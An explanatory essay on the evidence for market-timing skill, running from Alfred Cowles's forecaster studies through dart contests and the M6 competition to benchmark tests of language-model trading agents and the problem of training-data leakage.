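Of the 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish and 1,085 bearish, although the market ended the period a third lower. Cowles divided the period into 17 large rises and falls, and found that the consensus was right in every rise and wrong in every fall. A forecaster who was always bullish would produce the same pattern without any skill at timing the market. Cowles suspected that readers prefer good news and that gloomy forecasters therefore lose subscribers.

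Cowles concluded that the records "fail to disclose evidence of ability" to predict the market. But he also traced the best forecaster's record back to 1903. Three people had made the forecasts in turn, each successor a declared follower of the one before. They tried to recognize when the long-term trend had turned and then follow it. Cowles never named them, but his description would fit the Dow Theory.

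Over the 40 years, their advice returned 14.2 percent a year after brokerage fees, including dividends and interest on idle cash, compared with 10.9 percent for holding the Dow stocks. Cowles concluded that the success was "not entirely accidental," but warned that capital-gains tax might eliminate most of the advantage.

The choice of benchmark strongly affects whether the lead looks like luck. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the forecasters were in the market 60 percent of the time, cash paid 3 percent and volatility was 20 percent a year.

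| Benchmark | Benchmark return per year | Forecasters' lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 10.9% | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Random timing with 60% exposure | 7.7% | 6.5 points | 1.5 points |

The forecaster's lead over buy-and-hold is less than two standard errors, but the lead over random timing is more than four, which is hard to dismiss as luck even for the best of 11 forecasters. Cowles chose this forecaster after seeing the last 15½ years of the record, so the years from 1903 to 1927 are the fairer test. Cowles also cited his study of price sequences with Jones as support, though the use of averaged prices explains part of the pattern they found.

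### Economists, analysts and darts

The Livingston Survey has collected economists' forecasts of the American stock market since the middle of the 20th century. *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2022) cites three studies in which the average expert forecast no better than a random walk six and twelve months ahead. However, nobody pays these experts for accuracy, and some may prefer an unusual forecast because being right when everyone else is wrong would improve their reputation.

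Bao and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments, with rewards for accuracy. Japanese financial analysts and students from an elite university forecast artificial random walks, unlabeled share prices, and the Nikkei index three to four weeks ahead. The analysts had no overall advantage on the first two but did better on the Nikkei. They could use paid data services, and most had forecast the index within the past year. This is evidence of expertise relative to students, but it doesn't establish that the analysts beat the no-change forecast, because both groups could have done worse than it.

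The Wall Street Journal ran public contests in which investment professionals each chose a share and the newspaper's staff chose others by throwing darts at the stock pages. In 1998 it reported the results of 100 six-month contests. The professionals beat the darts in 61 of them but beat the Dow in only 51. Their shares gained 10.8 percent on average, compared with 4.5 percent for the darts and 6.8 percent for the Dow.

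If the contests were independent, unskilled professionals would win 61 or more about 2 percent of the time. But a new contest began each month while earlier ones were still running, so they were not independent. The professionals also chose riskier shares. If cash earned 2.5 percent over six months and their shares moved 1.4 times as much as the market (illustrative figures), risk alone would lift the expected gain from 6.8 to 8.5 percent. Leaving out dividends also favored professionals who chose fast-growing companies that paid little.

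Publishing the professionals' picks raised their prices. Brad Barber and Douglas Loeffler found in 1993 that the picks rose about 4 percent more than expected within two days of the column, and that part of this gain disappeared within weeks. The jump counted toward the contest result, but a reader who bought after seeing the column would have missed much of it.

### Ten million random indexes

Random choices can beat a market index that is a poor match for them. Andrew Clare, Nicholas Motson and Stephen Thomas of Cass Business School in London showed this in 2013 with ten million random indexes of large American companies. For each year from 1969 to 2011, a computer drew one company at a time from the 1,000 largest, making 1,000 draws with repeats allowed, and gave each draw a weight of 0.1 percent. Nearly all the random indexes beat the index that weights companies by market value.

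Each of the 1,000 companies has an expected weight of 0.1 percent in a random index, whatever its size. In a market-weighted index, the largest may have a weight of several percent and the smallest almost none. Random weights therefore shift money from the largest companies toward the smaller ones on the list, which did better over those decades. Keeping those weights also requires regular trading, while a market-weighted index largely adjusts itself as prices move.

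The ten million indexes are close to ten million copies of one result. The number of times a company is drawn has a standard deviation of about 1, so a typical weight differs from 0.1 percent by another 0.1 percent. If each company's own news moves its shares by 30 percent a year, a random index strays from an equally weighted one by

√1,000 × 0.1% × 30% = 0.95 percent a year.

Over 43 years with new weights each year, the average annual difference shrinks to about 0.14 points. If equal weighting beat market weighting by 1.5 points a year, practically no random index would have trailed the market index. The simulation measures the effect of holding smaller companies very precisely but can't show whether that effect will last. For a fund that spreads its money evenly over many shares, random weights are a fairer benchmark than the market index.

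### The M6 competition

Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran the M6 competition, a live forecasting test, from March 2022 to February 2023. It had 163 teams and covered 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds over twelve four-week periods. Teams estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20 percent. Teams also chose portfolios, whose return relative to risk was compared with that of a portfolio holding equal amounts of all 100 assets.

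Just under a quarter of the teams beat the forecasting benchmark and fewer than a third beat the investment benchmark.

The forecasting result is less damning than it looks, because a team with no information scores worse by guessing than by giving each fifth the benchmark's 20 percent. The scoring rule adds up the probabilities from the lowest fifth to the highest, squares the gap between each running total and the outcome's, and averages the five squares. Lower scores are better, and the benchmark averages 0.16. Suppose a team with no information changes its probabilities from 20 percent each to 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10. The first four running totals are each 0.1 too high, so its average score worsens by 4 × 0.1² / 5, to 0.168. Most teams that depart from equal probabilities without skill would therefore lose to the benchmark. A few skilled teams could still be among the winners, but luck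 has a large effect in a single year of returns.

### Language models as traders

A language-model agent reads prices, news and company accounts, then issues orders to buy, sell or hold. Most tests of these agents use individual shares, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the agents can time an index.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, using a system called FINSABER. They first repeated an earlier test on four well-known stocks from October 2022 to April 2023, charging commissions of about half a cent a share. FinMem's creators had reported a gain of 62 percent on Tesla. Li and colleagues got 20 percent with the model GPT-4o-mini and 5 percent with the larger GPT-4o. Both results beat holding Tesla, which lost 20 percent, but FinMem trailed buy-and-hold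 on Netflix and Microsoft with either model.

They then extended the test to 2004–2024 and used a fixed procedure to choose shares from past members of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the exchange. This prevents researchers from picking famous winners in hindsight. The table shows average results per share for two of the procedures. ARIMA is a statistical model that forecasts from past prices.

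| Strategy | Return per year, random shares | Sharpe ratio | Return per year, recent winners | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

Li and colleagues report that buy-and-hold did significantly better than both agents, with p-values as low as 0.000003. Those p-values are probably too small, because shares held in the same year rise and fall together and don't provide separate evidence.

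The agents did poorly largely because they had low exposure to the market. They could only buy shares or hold cash, and for every 1 percent the market moved, FinMem's returns moved about 0.5 percent on recent winners and 0.2 percent on calm shares. FinMem's alpha, its return after adjusting for this exposure, was −1.3 percent on recent winners and −1.0 percent on calm shares. FinAgent's was 6.6 and −0.2 percent. None of these figures was statistically significant. Neither agent did measurably worse than an unskilled trader with the same exposure, but both were poor substitutes for buy-and-hold.

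Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. The conclusion about bull markets is better supported, because they counted a calendar year as a bear market only if the S&P 500 fell by at least 20 percent. Between 2004 and 2023 that happened only in 2008, though 2022 just missed the threshold.

### Four months with newer models

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *StockBench*, gave 13 models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large companies from the Dow. The test ran for 82 trading days, from March 3 to June 30, 2025, without trading costs. Each model made one set of decisions a day and completed the period three times. The benchmark bought equal amounts of all 20 shares and held them. These are some of the average results:

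| Trader | Return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| Buy-and-hold | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | 14.4% |

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models "struggle to outperform" buy-and-hold, but in their results eight of the 13 had higher returns than buy-and-hold. These returns are weak evidence about skill either way. If an agent's portfolio typically strays from the benchmark by 8 percent in a year, it would typically stray by 4.6 percent over 82 days, which is more than twice the best model's lead. The three runs don't solve this problem, because they all used the same four months of prices.

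All 13 models' portfolios had smaller falls than the benchmark, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that agents can manage risk. However, the agents started with only cash, and holding some cash reduces any fall. A portfolio kept 90 percent invested and 10 percent in cash would have fallen by about 13.7 percent, close to the models' median of 13.9 percent.

The results also depended on details of the test. When Chen and colleagues changed the number of shares available, Kimi-K2's average return ranged from −4.6 percent with five shares to 3.2 percent with ten. Every agent trailed buy-and-hold in one additional period, January to April 2025, and beat it in another, May to August. This uniformity suggests that the agents shared a tendency that suited the second market but not the first, so their results provide much less evidence than 13 independent tests would.

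Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared the agents with matched random strategies, such as lottery trading. The models they tested are also old by December 2026 standards, so their failures are weak evidence about newer models.

### When the model has already seen the answers

A language model learns from text that includes past prices and news, so a test on old data may measure memory. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4o can recall closing values of the S&P 500 from its training period, sometimes almost perfectly. Even a little recall would be valuable. Suppose a model has memorized the market's direction on one day in ten and guesses on the others. Its hit rate is

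0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent,

which would earn about 17.6 percent a year before costs on the assumptions used earlier for daily hit rates. On new data the advantage would disappear.

This form of leakage is hard to remove. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, telling models to ignore later knowledge did not stop the recall. Hiding company names and dates didn't work reliably either, because models could infer them from small clues. Models trained only on text from before the test period avoided the problem. Another method estimates what a prompt makes the model recall and subtracts it, which reduced inflated returns by up to 67 percent.

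The survey also describes a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent after the training cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. Leakage would cause such a drop, but so could a less favorable market. Subtracting the change in a buy-and-hold strategy's ratio over the same dates would help separate the two effects.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives more direct evidence, though for company forecasts rather than index trading. It measures how well Llama-3.3-70B recalled each company's results from each period. Where recall was stronger, the model's forecasts of company investment were more closely related to actual investment. This link vanished in 2024, just after the model's December 2023 cutoff. A change in market conditions doesn't easily explain why the advantage followed recall so closely.

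Li and colleagues argue that leakage could only have helped their agents, which strengthens the evidence that the agents failed. This is plausible but not certain, because in one study in the survey, a model's general knowledge of a company distracted it more than hindsight helped it.

Chen and colleagues used prices from 2025, which avoids most of the risk that the models had seen them in training. Several of the models came out after the test period ended, so the test relies on correct cutoff dates. The survey reports that models' actual knowledge tends to end months before the date their makers state, which is reassuring.

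### Live records and backtests

Live trials prevent leakage, because a model's training data can't include future prices. They also prevent researchers from adjusting a rule until it fits the test data. But live trials of language models have been very short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents for 50 days on shares and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Models that did well in one market did not do well in the other, and high scores on general tests did not predict trading success. After 50 trading days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, so rankings would look nearly random even if some models were much better traders.

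*When Agents Trade* (2025) describes an ongoing live test of four agent designs trading shares and cryptocurrencies. An agent's design affected its results more than its language model did. Some agents took large risks, while others traded cautiously. These differences in exposure could explain the results even if the agents were equally skilled.

Live records can also mislead when they cover only the forecasters that survived. When Cowles returned to his 24 publications, more than half had shut down. Suppose none had any skill and the 11 with the best results up to 1932 survived. With the volatility assumed earlier, their lucky start alone would raise their average result by about 1.5 points a year over the full 15½ years. The survivors' actual lead over the random record was only 0.2 points. The bias would be smaller if gloomy publications closed because readers disliked them, as Cowles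 suspected. A backtest can include the failures if someone has kept the data, and Li and colleagues did include companies that had left the exchange.

A live trial would need about six years to detect a true Sharpe ratio of 1, and developers replace their models long before that. Researchers could keep the agent's instructions fixed and switch to each new model as it appears, but the results would then apply to the method rather than to any one model. Cowles made the same choice when he treated three successive forecasters as one.
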